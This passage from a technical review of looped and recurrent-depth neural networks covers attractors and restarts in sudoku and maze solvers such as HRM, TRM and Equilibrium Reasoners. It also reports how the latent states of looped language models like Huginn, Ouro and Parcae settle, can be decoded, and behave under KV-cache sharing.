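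Path independence does not require convergence to a fixed point. One maze network ended in one orbit under ordinary looping and a different one under a root-finder, and scored 99.98% and 99.97% respectively. Networks did not need to converge during training either. Some that trained with only five loops were far from settled and did poorly at that depth, but solved the task perfectly when run for many more loops.

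The score can also flag individual answers that are likely wrong, without an answer key. In the prefix-sum networks, inputs on which different starts gave different answers were mostly ones the network got wrong. The score cannot detect an error when the loop's only attractor is a wrong answer, because every start then leads to that answer.

### Two recursive puzzle solvers

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model and TRM both start every puzzle from the same fixed state, and neither has a guarantee of path independence. Wang and colleagues built the Hierarchical Reasoning Model from two transformers of four layers each. A fast network f_L updates one latent state, z_L, and a slow network f_H updates another, z_H:

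z_L ← f_L(z_L + z_H + x)

z_H ← f_H(z_L + z_H)

A single pass through the model, which Wang and colleagues call a segment, goes as follows.

1. The fast network updates z_L twice while z_H stays fixed.
2. The slow network updates z_H once, using the new z_L.
3. Both steps repeat, which brings the segment to four fast and two slow updates, or 24 layers.
4. An output layer reads a complete answer from z_H, and a small extra layer estimates whether stopping now is better than going on.

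Each new segment continues from the states the previous one left. There are at most 16 segments, which makes 384 layers. Training computes the error and updates the weights after every segment, a method known as deep supervision. The gradient flows back only through the last fast update and the last slow one, which assumes that the states have reached a fixed point by then.

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) questions whether the two states have settled by the time the training method assumes they have. Wang and colleagues illustrated convergence with a run of seven slow cycles of seven fast updates each, but their experiments used two cycles of two. Even in the longer run, the step change of the slow state, z_H, stayed clearly above zero. In the shorter runs, the fast network updates only once after z_H changes before the training method treats both states as settled.

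TRM drops the fixed-point assumption and the second network. Jolicoeur-Martineau observed that z_H decodes to the model's current answer, while z_L decodes to nothing sensible and serves as scratch space. TRM therefore keeps an answer y and a scratch state z, and updates both with a single two-layer network. It updates z six times from x, y and z, then updates y once from y and z. It repeats this round three times per segment, which makes 42 layers per segment and 672 over sixteen segments. The gradient flows through all seven updates of the last round.

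| Model | Sudoku-Extreme | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 55.0% | 27 million |
| TRM | 87.4% | 5 million |
| TRM with separate fast and slow networks | 82.4% | 10 million |
| TRM with fewer updates (two of z, two rounds) | 73.7% | 5 million |
| TRM with attention | 74.7% | 7 million |

The version that does best on sudoku is not strictly a transformer, because it mixes information between cells with a feed-forward network instead of attention. For the larger mazes, Jolicoeur-Martineau kept attention.

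The two speeds seem to matter little. At equal parameter counts, *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) found that one shared network did better on mazes and on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which each task has its own hidden rule. Separate networks did slightly better on sudoku. Jolicoeur-Martineau also cites an analysis by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs that benchmark, in which deep supervision raised the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's accuracy from 19% to 39%, while recursion within a segment added about three points. So most of the benefit came from carrying a state through repeated, separately corrected attempts.

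### Reasoning or guessing

To study what the Hierarchical Reasoning Model does in those attempts, Ren and Liu began with puzzles that should have been trivial, complete sudokus with one row or a single digit removed. The model often found the answer in the first segments and then changed it to a wrong one, and it sometimes failed even with one blank cell. It kept its solution on only about 75% of these puzzles. Its extremely hard training puzzles had given it little practice at leaving a nearly finished grid unchanged. Adding a partly solved copy of each training puzzle removed the failure and raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 55.0% to 59.9%.

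On hard puzzles, the average error falls smoothly from one segment to the next, but the error on any individual puzzle does not. Ren and Liu found that some runs solve the puzzle almost at once, some solve it late and suddenly, some settle on a wrong grid, and some wander or oscillate without solving it.

To see why some runs succeed only late, Ren and Liu took a puzzle with a late success and started the model from many points on a plane through its latent space. Two points attracted the state, one correct and one misleading, with a clear boundary between their regions. The model solved the puzzle in one or two segments when it started nearer the correct point, but when it started nearer the misleading one, it stayed there for a long and variable time, or permanently. Ren and Liu also counted the rule violations in the decoded grids, which are digits that appear twice in a row, column or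 box. The misleading point was a shallow local minimum of that count, so the number of violations has to rise before it falls to zero.

The "misleading attractor" in such a puzzle cannot strictly be an attractor for the runs that escape it. The model is deterministic, so a state that enters an attractor's basin never leaves. A run that lingers and then escapes must have passed near something weaker, perhaps a bottleneck like the one that slows Kim's fold networks, or a fixed point that attracts states along most directions and repels them along one. This weakens the claim that the model is guessing. In a bottleneck, the state advances slightly with every loop even while the decoded answer stays wrong, so a flat error followed by a sudden drop is compatible with steady hidden progress. This does not apply to runs that settle permanently on a wrong grid, which more loops do not help.

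If the model is guessing, giving it more attempts should help. Ren and Liu first disturbed the latent state directly, which helped the model solve some puzzles it had failed but mostly made it unstable. They then varied the attempts in two indirect ways. The first, relabeling, swaps digits in the puzzle, such as every 3 with every 7, and translates the answer back afterwards. The second runs ten snapshots of the model saved at different points in training. Both methods take the most common answer among the runs that halted.

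| Method | Sudoku-Extreme |
|---|---|
| One run | 55.0% |
| Ten training snapshots | 64.2% |
| Nine relabeled versions | 73.2% |
| Snapshots and relabeling | 85.4% |
| Both, after training with partly solved puzzles | 96.9% |

On Maze-Hard, the combined methods raised accuracy from 74.5% to 93.3%, and the snapshots alone raised it to 92.1%. Wrong attractors were rare on this benchmark, and most failures came from runs that did not stay on a solution.

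These gains show that the model can solve many puzzles that a single run misses. They are weaker evidence about whether it guesses, because voting among several models also improves ordinary networks that have no loop. The attempts also did not have the same independent chance of success on every puzzle. If each had an independent 55% chance, all nine would fail on fewer than one puzzle in a thousand, yet relabeling left 27% unsolved. The vote may have discarded some correct answers, but the model must have failed many of those puzzles under nearly every labeling. Neither method strictly restarts the loop. Relabeling changes the input and the snapshots change the weights, so each attempt runs a slightly different loop from the same start.

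### Training a loop for restarts

A model that has only ever started from one state has had no reason to behave well from any other. Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026), in *Equilibrium Reasoners*, took the TRM design and trained it from random starting states, with a little noise in every update:

z ← z + 0.95 · (f(z, x) − z) + 0.01 · noise

They then used test-time compute for depth, the number of segments in one run, and breadth, the number of runs from different random starts. To pick one answer from several runs without a program that checks the rules, they selected the run whose state changed least in its final segments. In the next table, Maze-Unique is a set of 30 × 30 mazes with only one shortest path each.

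| Model and compute | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Unique |
|---|---|---|
| TRM design, one fixed start, 16 segments | 84.8% | 44.9% |
| Trained from random starts, 16 segments | 86.0% | 68.6% |
| Random starts and noise, 16 segments | 86.4% | 82.2% |
| The same model, 64 segments | 93.0% | 88.9% |
| The same model, 128 runs of 64 segments | 99.8% | 93.0% |

The full procedure takes about 344,000 layer evaluations per sudoku, for 128 runs of 64 segments, but the runs can go in parallel, so the longest chain of dependent steps is only 2,688 layers. One long run does nearly as well. On a random sample of 2,048 of the sudokus, a single run solved 90.9% with 64 segments and 96.1% with 1,024 segments, while 128 runs of 64 segments solved 97.9%. The restarts therefore added 1.8 points over the long run and used eight times the computation, though with a much shorter wait if enough hardware is available.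 A transformer version gained even more from additional compute, going from 74.7% to 95.9% on Sudoku-Extreme, so the result does not depend on the feed-forward mixing of the best sudoku model.

Huang and colleagues ran 512 random starts on each of 256 sudokus to map where the runs ended. They distinguish four situations, which differ in the kind of compute that helps.

| Attractors for the puzzle | Longer runs | More starts |
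|---|---|---|
| None is correct | no help | no help |
| A correct one competes with wrong ones | help only inside the right basin | help most |
| The correct one has a narrow or weak basin | help the state settle once it is inside | raise the chance of getting in |
| The correct one has a broad, stable basin | help reliably | add little |

The training changes were meant to move puzzles towards the last row. On mazes, the measure of path dependence across 128 starts fell from 28.6% for plain TRM to 1.3%. This limits what restarts can do, since they only help where starts disagree. On Sudoku-Extreme, the 128 runs still solved 6.8 percentage points more puzzles than one run, so different starts, or the noise along the way, must have led to different answers on at least that share of puzzles.

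Choosing the run that settled best works only if the model was trained with random starts and noise. In plain TRM, a run can settle firmly on a wrong grid, and choosing this way could do worse than a majority vote. After training with random starts and noise, it did better than the vote for the same number of runs. Huang and colleagues add that a small step change, even where it means that a fixed point is near, shows that the answer is right only if that fixed point decodes to the right answer, with enough margin that a slightly different state would decode the same way.

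The loop reached 84.0% when a small network computed its starting state from the puzzle, compared with 86.0% for random starts. Each figure comes from a single run, but the results give no sign that the loop needed a good first guess.

### Stable and wrong

Helbling, Bryutkin and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Reasoning Models*, provide the clearest example of loops that settle on wrong answers. They started from a flow model, a network that learns to turn random noise into a solution through many small steps. At each step, a transformer predicts the finished solution. Helbling and colleagues fed this prediction back to the transformer as an additional input, which creates a loop. With the noisy state held fixed, the loop is

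s(k+1) = D(s(k), x)

where D is the transformer and s the predicted solution. The state of this loop is a complete candidate answer, so anyone can read it after every pass.

| Training method | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Unique | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow model without feedback | 13.1% | 77.6% | 62.3% |
| With feedback | 32.6% | 96.2% | 36.9% |
| With feedback and Fixed-Point Forcing | 99.2% | 98.0% | 99.9% |

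Zebra is a set of logic puzzles about which attributes belong to which house. Each figure is an average over three training runs, and the results behind the two lower Zebra figures varied widely between runs.

With feedback alone, the sudoku model stopped improving after it had solved about a third of the puzzles. Its step change kept shrinking while its error against the correct solution grew, so it was becoming more confident in wrong grids. Helbling and colleagues then tested whether the step change could be used to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one, was 0.50, no better than guessing.

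They blame a mismatch between training and use. In training, the network saw only its own first prediction, made from a mixture of noise and the true solution. In use, it works from predictions it has already revised many times, and it never learned to correct the errors that survive several revisions. Fixed-Point Forcing closes the gap by running the network on its own predictions for a number of steps, then training it from the result. The architecture and the training target stay the same. After this training, additional passes kept solving more puzzles, and the AUROC rose to 1.00.

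The same network lost the wrong fixed points when it trained on its own intermediate states, so looping alone didn't cause them. They also depend on how hard the task is. On an easier set of sudokus, feedback without the new training raised accuracy from about 30% to 99%. Helbling and colleagues caution that convergence suggests success but doesn't guarantee it, and the perfect AUROC comes from one benchmark on which every puzzle has a single solution.

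Their model matched the best sudoku accuracy they measured for Equilibrium Reasoners, 98.7%, with about 1/44 of the arithmetic. A large part of the benefit of restarts may therefore come from compensating for basins that better training would have removed.

### Removing an oscillation

Park and Rusch studied a smaller disturbance in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*. Instead of moving the whole state, they removed one oscillating part of it. Their explanation of why this should matter fits into two numbers. Let u be a part of the state that flips sign and shrinks by 5% in every loop. Let e stand for the rest, which would halve in every loop if it were left alone but also receives u:

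u ← −0.95u

e ← 0.5e + u

Starting from e = 1 and u = 0, e falls below 0.001 after 10 loops. Starting from e = 1 and u = 1, it takes 128 loops because the slow part, u, delays the fast part, e.

Their theorem generalizes this to any case where an oscillation drives the rest of the state and shrinks more slowly than the rest does. If the oscillation's size is multiplied by r each loop, the rest needs ln(1/δ) / (−ln r) loops, plus a constant that does not depend on δ, to stay within a distance δ of the fixed point. The first term is the number of loops that a spectral radius of r would give. In the example, the two terms are about 135 and −7. If r is 1, the rest of the state never settles. The theorem describes a linear approximation, so it applies only close to a fixed point.

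Park and Rusch tested it on the fixed-point model of Movahedi and colleagues and on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. The slow part flips back and forth in the fixed-point model and spirals inward at about four degrees per step in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. They took runs already close to the solution, removed the oscillating part once and let the unchanged loop continue. The runs settled earlier by about as much as the theory predicted, with the same decoded answer. The median settling time fell from 218 to 162 layer evaluations in the fixed-point model and from 768 to 672 in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model.

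In another experiment on the fixed-point model, Park and Rusch halved the alternating part of every update from a chosen loop onwards. The outcome depended on which loop they chose.

| What they weakened | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The oscillation, before the answer had stabilized | −5.9 points | −13.1 to −0.6 |
| Equally large motion in another direction, at the same stage | −1.1 points | −2.8 to 0.0 |
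| The oscillation, after the answer had stabilized | 0.0 points | 0.0 to 0.0 |

Late in the run, the oscillation only delays the state from settling. Early on, it seems to contribute to the answer, but this result is uncertain because its interval is wide and overlaps the control's. It still gives a reason not to damp every oscillation. The answer also stops changing many loops before the state does.

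The redesigned model, the Quotient Recurrent Reasoner (QRR), makes one kind of motion harmless rather than trying to remove oscillations. Each token's vector can be viewed as a set of arrows in a plane. QRR's layers guarantee that if all of a token's arrows turn by the same angle, the output does not change and the next state differs only by that turn. Different tokens can turn by different angles, so attention aligns the tokens' angles before comparing them. The angles between the arrows of one token still carry information.

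Two states that differ only by such turns count as the same state, and the model stops when its next state is the same as the current one in this sense. A single arrow that turns by 90 degrees in every loop therefore counts as at rest, even though it would circle forever.

| Sudoku-Extreme | Fixed-point model | QRR |
|---|---|---|
| Solved, both trained by Park and Rusch | 83.7% | 97.9% |
| Loops before stopping, median | 122 | 27 |
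| Stopped on a wrong answer, share of stopped runs | 8.9% | 0.1% |
| Time per puzzle, median | 5.4 seconds | 1.9 seconds |

The stopping figures for the fixed-point model come from a stronger version than the one that scored 83.7% in the first row. The released version solved 91.5%, still less than QRR. QRR stopped within its limit on 98% of the puzzles. The two models performed equally well on Maze-Hard.

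The theorem motivates this design but does not explain its success. QRR also uses momentum, so each update continues part of the previous one, and without momentum its accuracy fell to 87.8%. Its guaranteed harmless turns need not correspond to the slow oscillations in the other two models. QRR still oscillates in ways its symmetry does not cover, although no single slow oscillation dominates.

### Who does the exploring

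In the 128 restarts of Equilibrium Reasoners, each run goes to one attractor, and a procedure outside the loop varies the runs and chooses among their results. Similarly, a program can run Newton's method from 1 and from −1 to find both square roots of 2, then keep the positive one. The program has searched, but the loop inside it has only converged twice, because neither run uses any information from the other. If search means that a latent state visits rival answers before it ends on one, the loop in Equilibrium Reasoners also only converges, and the exploration comes from the procedure around it.

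Unlike Newton's method, the loop was trained so that settling is tied to being correct. The selection rule works only because of this training, since it chooses among runs by how firmly each has settled, without an answer key or a list of sudoku rules.

There is less evidence of search within a single run. The runs that stay near a misleading grid and then solve the puzzle fit the definition, since the state passes one candidate on its way to another. A TRM run on a sudoku, which Huang and colleagues decoded after every segment, also fits. The model revised cells it had already filled, including correct ones, and one cell alternated between 2 and 6, with a single 3, before the whole grid became consistent. The model might have been comparing candidates, but its state might equally have been oscillating in the way Park and Rusch measured, with the readout rounding it to one digit and then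 the other. Their early-suppression result suggests that such oscillation can affect the answer, but it doesn't show that the model uses it to compare candidates.

A stricter standard for exploration would require a failed attempt to influence the next one, as when a person crosses out a digit and avoids it afterwards. Independent restarts cannot meet this standard because each begins without any record of the others, but a single loop could because its state carries over. One could test this by erasing the state each time the decoded grid breaks a rule. If the loop then returns to the same wrong grids more often than when it keeps its state, the state holds a memory of failed attempts.

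Search by restarting is also easier for an outsider to check than search within a run. Restarts leave a record of the number of runs, the answer from each one and the reason for picking the winner. A single run leaves only a sequence of latent states, and finding rival candidates in them requires a decoder that works on unfinished states.

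## Measurements inside looped language models

A looped language model's state holds one vector for each token of a text. No program can check whether those vectors are right, whereas researchers can decode a sudoku solver's latent state into a grid after each loop and count the mistakes. For language models, they have instead recorded how the vectors move from loop to loop, compared them with those of ordinary models, and tried to translate them back into words.

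### Four designs

Most of the measurements come from four models.

| Model | Parameters | Layers before, inside and after the loop | Loops in training | Input injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 3.5 billion | 2, 4, 2 | 32 on average | yes |
| Ouro | 1.4 billion | 0, 24, 0 | 4 | no |
| Parcae | 770 million | 6, 6, 6 | 8 on average | yes |
| Retrofitted Llama | 1 billion | 4, 6, 4 | 32 | yes |

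Huginn, Ouro and Parcae looped from the start of training. Retrofitted Llama began as Llama 3.2, an ordinary language model whose middle layers other researchers later turned into a loop.

Besides input injection, training also affects whether a model's state settles. Huginn and Parcae run a random number of loops at each training step, so the same coda has to read the state after ten, thirty or sixty loops, which is easiest if the state has stopped changing. Ouro has no coda and trains on its predictions at intermediate depths, as *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) describes. This training does not reward similarity between successive states.

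Training can also produce a loop that does nothing. Geiping and colleagues needed three attempts to train Huginn. In the first, the vectors of all the tokens in a text became nearly identical. In the second, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, so it predicted text equally well after one loop and after 32. In the third, they changed the normalization and lowered the learning rate, and the model began to use its loops.

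### Fixed points, orbits and drifts in Huginn

Geiping and colleagues ran the trained model for 128 loops on a few prompts, treated the last state as an approximate limit, and measured how far each token's state was from it after every loop. Tokens settled at very different speeds, although training had always given every token in a text the same number of loops. In a question that a safe model should refuse, the key words, "really wrong", settled most slowly. Three consecutive identical dots behaved differently from one another, and the state of the token "school" moved towards its limit and away again.

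To see the shape of the motion, they used principal component analysis to find the six directions along which the states vary most, then plotted the states along those directions. They saw three kinds of path.

| Path | Examples | Possible use, according to Geiping and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | many tokens | none suggested |
| Orbit | "3" in a word problem about a 3-egg omelette, "makes", "thinks" | handling numbers and planning the structure of a response |
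| Drift, which they call a slider | "wrong" | counting the loops |

The suggested uses of the orbits are guesses. The guess about numbers is reasonable because transformers without loops sometimes develop periodic patterns when they learn arithmetic, but the orbits also appeared on words unrelated to arithmetic.

Huginn followed the same paths when it started from other random states, and Geiping and colleagues conclude that it is path-independent. Their test is weaker than swapping end states between mazes, because a random starting state doesn't encode a competing answer.

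In one test, Huginn stopped looping on each token once its next-token probabilities had almost stopped changing. It stopped earliest on high-school mathematics and ran about 3.5 loops longer on moral scenarios. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the number of loops measures how much calculation a question needs. The next token in mathematical text may be easier to predict.

### How rare the exceptions are

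Blayney and colleagues counted how often tokens failed to settle when Huginn ran for 128 loops on every question in the test set of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. A token counted as settled if its state pointed in nearly the same direction as its final state (a cosine similarity of at least 0.95) in 90% of the loops. How often tokens settled depended on the text before the question.

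| Text before the question | Tokens that did not settle | Questions with at least one such token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02% | 0.76% |
| Short instruction about mathematics | 0.01% | 0.45% |
| Long description of Huginn's character | 0.14% | 2.81% |
| Padding of the same length | 0.05% | 0.83% |

Geiping and colleagues used the long description when they plotted their orbits. The orbits are real, but that prompt produces the most of them. Retrofitted Llama had almost no orbits under any prompt.

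These percentages depend on thresholds that Blayney and colleagues chose by looking at plots, though they found such behavior rare at other settings too. A cosine similarity of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees, so the method counts an orbit as settled if it stays within that angle of its end point. A small share of tokens can still matter, because a few tokens decide the answer to a word problem.

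### Each layer has its own fixed point

In their main comparison of the four models, Blayney and colleagues used 256 random GSM8K questions, each followed by its correct solution. They recorded the state after every layer, not only at the end of each loop, and measured its distance from the state after the same layer in loop 128.

This distance is measured to the state at loop 128, so it is zero there for any model. When a state settles, the distance falls close to zero early and stays there. Under the update z + 0.5, which drifts steadily, the state is still 32 away from its final value after 64 of the 128 loops. Huginn, Parcae and retrofitted Llama settled within a few loops, while Ouro kept drifting.

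In the models that settled, the layers settled at different points. The loop 0.5z + 3 from the earlier table shows why, if one layer halves the state and the next adds 3. At the fixed point, the state is 3 after the first layer and 6 after the second in every loop. It therefore looks constant when measured only at the end of each loop, but alternates between 3 and 6 when measured after every layer. The same holds for any number of layers, because once the whole block returns the state to where it was, each layer receives the same input as in the previous loop.

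Ouro's step change also shrank to a low level, even though its state never reached a fixed point. Small steps can still add up. If the step in loop t has length 1/t and all the steps point the same way, the 128th step is shorter than 0.01, but the state has moved more than 5, and the total keeps growing without limit. Ouro was also measured over 32 times as many loops as it was trained with, so the drift is weak evidence about what its first four loops do.

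Blayney and colleagues also measured the spectral radius of the matrix A, which determines how much of the old state the linear part of the loop carries over. It was 0.24 for Huginn and, for three ordinary models with retrofitted loops, 0.48 (Llama), 0.45 (TinyLlama) and 0.52 (OLMo-2). Training had therefore left these matrices in the stable range, where the standard initialization puts them. At 0.52, the linear part alone would shrink an error a thousandfold in eleven loops, but the whole loop may take much longer. Huginn's figure is the least informative, because the linear equation does not apply to it.

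### Why every loop repeats the same stages

The layers of an ordinary language model specialize. Early layers mostly mix information between tokens, middle layers build the representations that are most useful for other tasks, and late layers turn them into a prediction of the next token. Blayney and colleagues found that a looped model goes through these stages again in each loop, instead of spreading them over, say, 32 loops so that the first loops mix and the last ones predict.

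Researchers measured mixing with a score that is 0 when a token attends to a single other token and 1 when it spreads its attention evenly. They then compared how the score changes over the layers of one loop with how it changes over the layers of a similar ordinary model. The correlation was 0.89 for retrofitted Llama, 0.81 for Parcae, 0.47 for Ouro and −0.24 for Huginn. The high correlation for retrofitted Llama is unsurprising because its layers came from an ordinary model, but Parcae and Ouro developed the pattern without inheriting such layers.

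Part of the reason is that a layer's attention pattern can change between loops by at most a constant times the change in the state the layer receives, as Blayney and colleagues proved. Since the weights are the same in every loop, attention settles when the state does. Training probably contributes too, because a model trained with random loop counts, or with a prediction after each loop, has to finish every loop in a state that can produce a prediction.

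Ouro's loop contains all its layers, so the last layers turn the state into something close to a next-token prediction. The first layers of the next loop then turn it back into a more general representation. In Ouro's later loops, the accuracy of answers read directly from the state falls and then rises again.

Huginn's loop goes through none of the known stages. Blayney and colleagues attribute this to its normalization, which prevents the few very large values that ordinary models develop in their states. When they removed the source of those values from retrofitted Llama, its stages disappeared too. Even so, a simple classifier trained on Huginn's states to answer multiple-choice science questions became much more accurate over roughly the first ten loops, then stopped improving. Across the models, later loops did not make the next-token prediction noticeably more certain.

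A loop can do useful work by repeating the same operation, as Newton's method does. But it can do fewer kinds of work once its attention pattern stops changing. It can still pass information along a chain one position at a time. It can't do pointer doubling, which requires every token to attend to a different token in each loop. The measurements average over attention heads and questions, so they could miss a single head whose attention keeps changing.

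### Small steps inside a loop, large ones between blocks

Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025), in *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, trained a 12-layer transformer on web text. The model loops layer 4 by itself, then layers 5 and 6 together, then layer 7. The researchers recorded how far each loop moved the state and the angle between one step and the next.

Within each looped block, the steps became small in five to ten loops. Late in training, the cosine of the angle between successive steps settled between 0.5 and 0.65, or about 50 to 60 degrees. Successive steps therefore still pointed partly in the same direction, although Pappone and colleagues describe them as increasingly orthogonal (orthogonal steps are 90 degrees apart). The state moved much further between blocks than in an average loop step. They conclude that looping makes fine adjustments and moving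 to new layers makes coarse changes.

The size of that contrast depends on the measure, which divides the jump by the average loop step. If every step is half as long as the previous one, the average over ten loops is a fifth of the first step, so a jump as long as the first step gives a ratio of 5. Each block also mixes random noise into its starting state, which may account for part of the jump. The experiment used one small model, and Pappone and colleagues list the purely observational evidence among its limitations.

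They also used the geometry to decide when to stop looping. A rule that stops when the step change is small can stop too early if the state is moving slowly round a curve. Their rule instead stops when the difference between two successive steps is small twice in a row. It cut the time per token from about 580 to 360 milliseconds with almost no loss in quality, whereas the first rule lost quality at loose thresholds.

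It is unclear whether the geometry explains the gain. If two successive steps have the same length and a cosine of 0.5 between them, their difference is as long as each step, so at the measured angles both rules measure nearly the same number. Requiring two small readings in a row may have helped as much. The rule that uses the difference between steps would also stop at once on the drift z + 0.5, because its steps are all equal.

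### Looking for intermediate results

If a model works out 2 × 3 + 1 in steps, a 6 should show up somewhere in its state before the 7. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang et al., 2025) looked for such intermediate results in Huginn. The model received problems with three one-digit numbers, was told to write only the answer, and ran for 16 loops.

They translated the state into words in two ways. The logit lens treats an intermediate state as the final one and converts it directly into next-token probabilities. The coda lens first passes the state through Huginn's coda. The results depended on both the lens and which of the four looped layers the state came from. After the fourth layer, the logit lens gave words such as "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens gave digits. After the first layer, the logit lens gave mostly digits, while the coda lens gave words such as "answer" and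 "clarification". Someone who used the wrong lens for a layer would therefore conclude that it contained nothing about arithmetic.

Lu and colleagues then tracked the ranks of the intermediate and final results among all possible tokens, using the best layer for each lens. They used 67 problems that Huginn had solved and in which the two results were different single digits. Both results rose quickly in the first few loops, with the final one ahead. Around the sixth loop, their order reversed in most examples. This might mean that the model re-evaluated its answer, but Lu and colleagues found no clear sign of a step-by-step calculation.

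This is weak evidence against a written-style chain of thought in Huginn's loops. Huginn solved only 19% of the original 2,000 problems, so some of the 67 may be lucky guesses or remembered sums. The lenses read only the last token's vector, and the 6 could be in an earlier token's. A sum this short might also be computed within the four layers of a single loop, in which case its steps would not be spread over several loops.

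Ouro's intermediate states should be easier to read because it is trained to predict from them, and *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* describes Ouro's states as directly decodable. But *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) cites an unreviewed repository that found no intermediate values in a version of Ouro either. It also warns that a probe, a small classifier trained to find a piece of information in a model's states, may find information the model doesn't use, or miss information because the researcher defined the target badly.

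Looped models' states reveal whether an answer will be right more readily than they reveal the steps towards it. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe on these states predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, while the models' confidence in their tokens gave 0.515, close to guessing. In Huginn, correctness became easier to predict from the states with more loops. But a separate language model that saw only the text predicted correctness about as well across questions, so the probe may largely have picked up how hard the question looked.

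### Keeping only the last loop's memory

The strongest evidence that settling matters in practice comes from a method of saving memory. When a transformer writes text, each attention layer stores a key and a value for every earlier token. The key determines how much later tokens attend to that token, and the value is the information they take from it. A looped model normally stores a separate set for each loop, so a token in its third loop uses the keys and values from earlier tokens' third loop. *One Model to Loop Them All* (2026) reports that in Koi-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, the keys and values for a 128,000-token request take up 7.5 GiB with four loops, compared with 3.0 GiB with one.

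The alternative is to keep only the last loop's keys and values and let every loop of later tokens read those. In its first loop, the model then reads earlier tokens in their finished state, which it did not do in training. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* explains that this can work because the equation for the state at a fixed point contains only the end point, not the path to it.

A one-number example of its proof is the loop 0.5z + c, where z is the token's state and c stands for what the token reads from earlier tokens. In training, c changes as those tokens settle, for example 1, 2, 2.5, 2.75 and so on towards 3. With shared memory, c is 3 from the start. If z starts at 0, after five loops it is 5.2 in training and 5.8 with shared memory. After twenty loops, both are within a ten-thousandth of 6. Under the theorem, the two cases reach the same limit whenever the earlier tokens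 settle and the current token's update is a contraction that depends smoothly on them.

Prairie, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing*, tested this on existing models with a combined benchmark score.

| Model | Memory for every loop | Last loop's memory only |
|---|---|---|
| Huginn, 3.5 billion parameters | 41.0 | 40.5 |
| Parcae, 370 million | 20.5 | 19.9 |
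| Parcae, 1.3 billion | 28.8 | 21.4 |
| Ouro, 1.4 billion | 54.6 | 25.2 |

Huginn settles, and its score barely changes with shared memory, while Ouro drifts and loses more than half its score. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* reports the same contrast in models trained for the paper. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with exactly five loops solved 50.6% of GSM8K problems with full memory and 21.2% with shared memory. Models trained on a distribution of loop counts broad enough to include deep runs lost very little.

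The larger Parcae models complicate this account because they seem to converge but still fail when all their memory is shared. Prairie and colleagues traced the failure to the first layer in the first loop. In a 770-million-parameter Parcae, sharing all the memory raised perplexity from 11.86 to 34.24, and keeping one extra set of keys and values, from that layer in that loop, restored the original perplexity. Adding the same constant correction to every token worked almost as well. Without a repair, the final states could differ from the normal ones by more than their own length. A loop that contracted everywhere would eventually recover from an error in the first loop, so these models either have more than one fixed point or had not converged after the eight loops tested. In either case, the path can affect the final state even when a model seems to converge.

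Settling may also be a matter of degree. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports changes of −2.12 to +0.42 points when its model shares the last loop's memory at four loops, and Koi-4B loses 0 to 3%. Four loops are therefore enough for sharing to work in some models, though not in Ouro. Even in Ouro, the later loops resemble each other more. *LoopKV* (2026) found that loops 3 and 4 had 76% of their most strongly attended tokens in common, while loop 1 shared only 39 to 44% with any later loop.

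Although a state near its fixed point no longer depends on how the model reached it, the model still needs the loops to get there. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* also trained a small network to predict the settled state of a prompt directly, so that the model could skip most of the loops while reading the prompt. The model still used five loops for each token it wrote. In the 1.6-billion-parameter model, this lowered the GSM8K score from 47.9% to 32.9%, about what the model scored when it read the prompt with only two loops. The average drop on seven other benchmarks grew with model size, from 1.0 point at 100 million parameters to 4.5 points at 1.6 billion. In the models of Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, a good first guess had made the loop almost redundant, but here a trained predictor could not replace it.

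### What a trajectory cannot prove

A model's answer can change even when its state changes very little in a step. Suppose each of Huginn's 5,280 numbers per token is about 1 in size, so the vector has a length of about 73. If the choice between two answers depends on whether one of those numbers is above 0.5, moving it from 0.49 to 0.51 switches the answer but changes the state by less than 0.03% of its length. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* counts a token as converged when its changes stay below 2%. This is reasonable for studying memory sharing, but it would miss such a switch.

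The percentage change in the state can also shrink only because the state is growing, as in the untrained model without injection that seemed to converge. *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (2026) reports a similar effect in small trained models, where the direction of the state settled while its length kept increasing.

A state's continued motion may not affect the model's predictions, because the coda may ignore the direction in which the state circles or drifts. Huginn's drift on the word "wrong" could be a counter, as Geiping and colleagues suggest, or a leftover that nothing uses, and the plots would look the same either way. Similarly, nearly all tokens settle, but that could happen whether the loops finished their work just before settling or long before.

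To tell these apart, a researcher has to change the state and check whether the answer changes. Lu and colleagues suggest activation patching, which copies part of the state from one run into another. If a loop stores the 6 while the model computes 2 × 3 + 1, replacing that part of the state with the matching part from 2 × 4 + 1 should change the answer from 7 to 9. If the answer stays at 7, later loops were not using the value stored there, even if a lens could read it clearly.

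## Accuracy as the number of loops grows

A cruder experiment than activation patching is to run a trained model for more loops and record its benchmark score each time. This requires neither access to the model's internals nor a guess about what they encode. Once the number of loops exceeds the number used in training, the score may collapse, level off or keep rising. If it levels off, the extra loops waste only computing time. Continued improvement would be the best evidence for reach, meaning answers that fewer loops cannot produce.

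### Huginn levels off

Huginn was trained with random loop counts that averaged 32. Smaller counts were most common, and much larger ones came up occasionally. Geiping and colleagues tested it at several loop counts on multiple-choice questions, where random guessing would score 25%. The two ARC sets contain school science questions, and in HellaSwag the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage.

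| Loops | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.9 | 24.1 | 29.3 |
| 4 | 57.2 | 23.0 | 36.1 |
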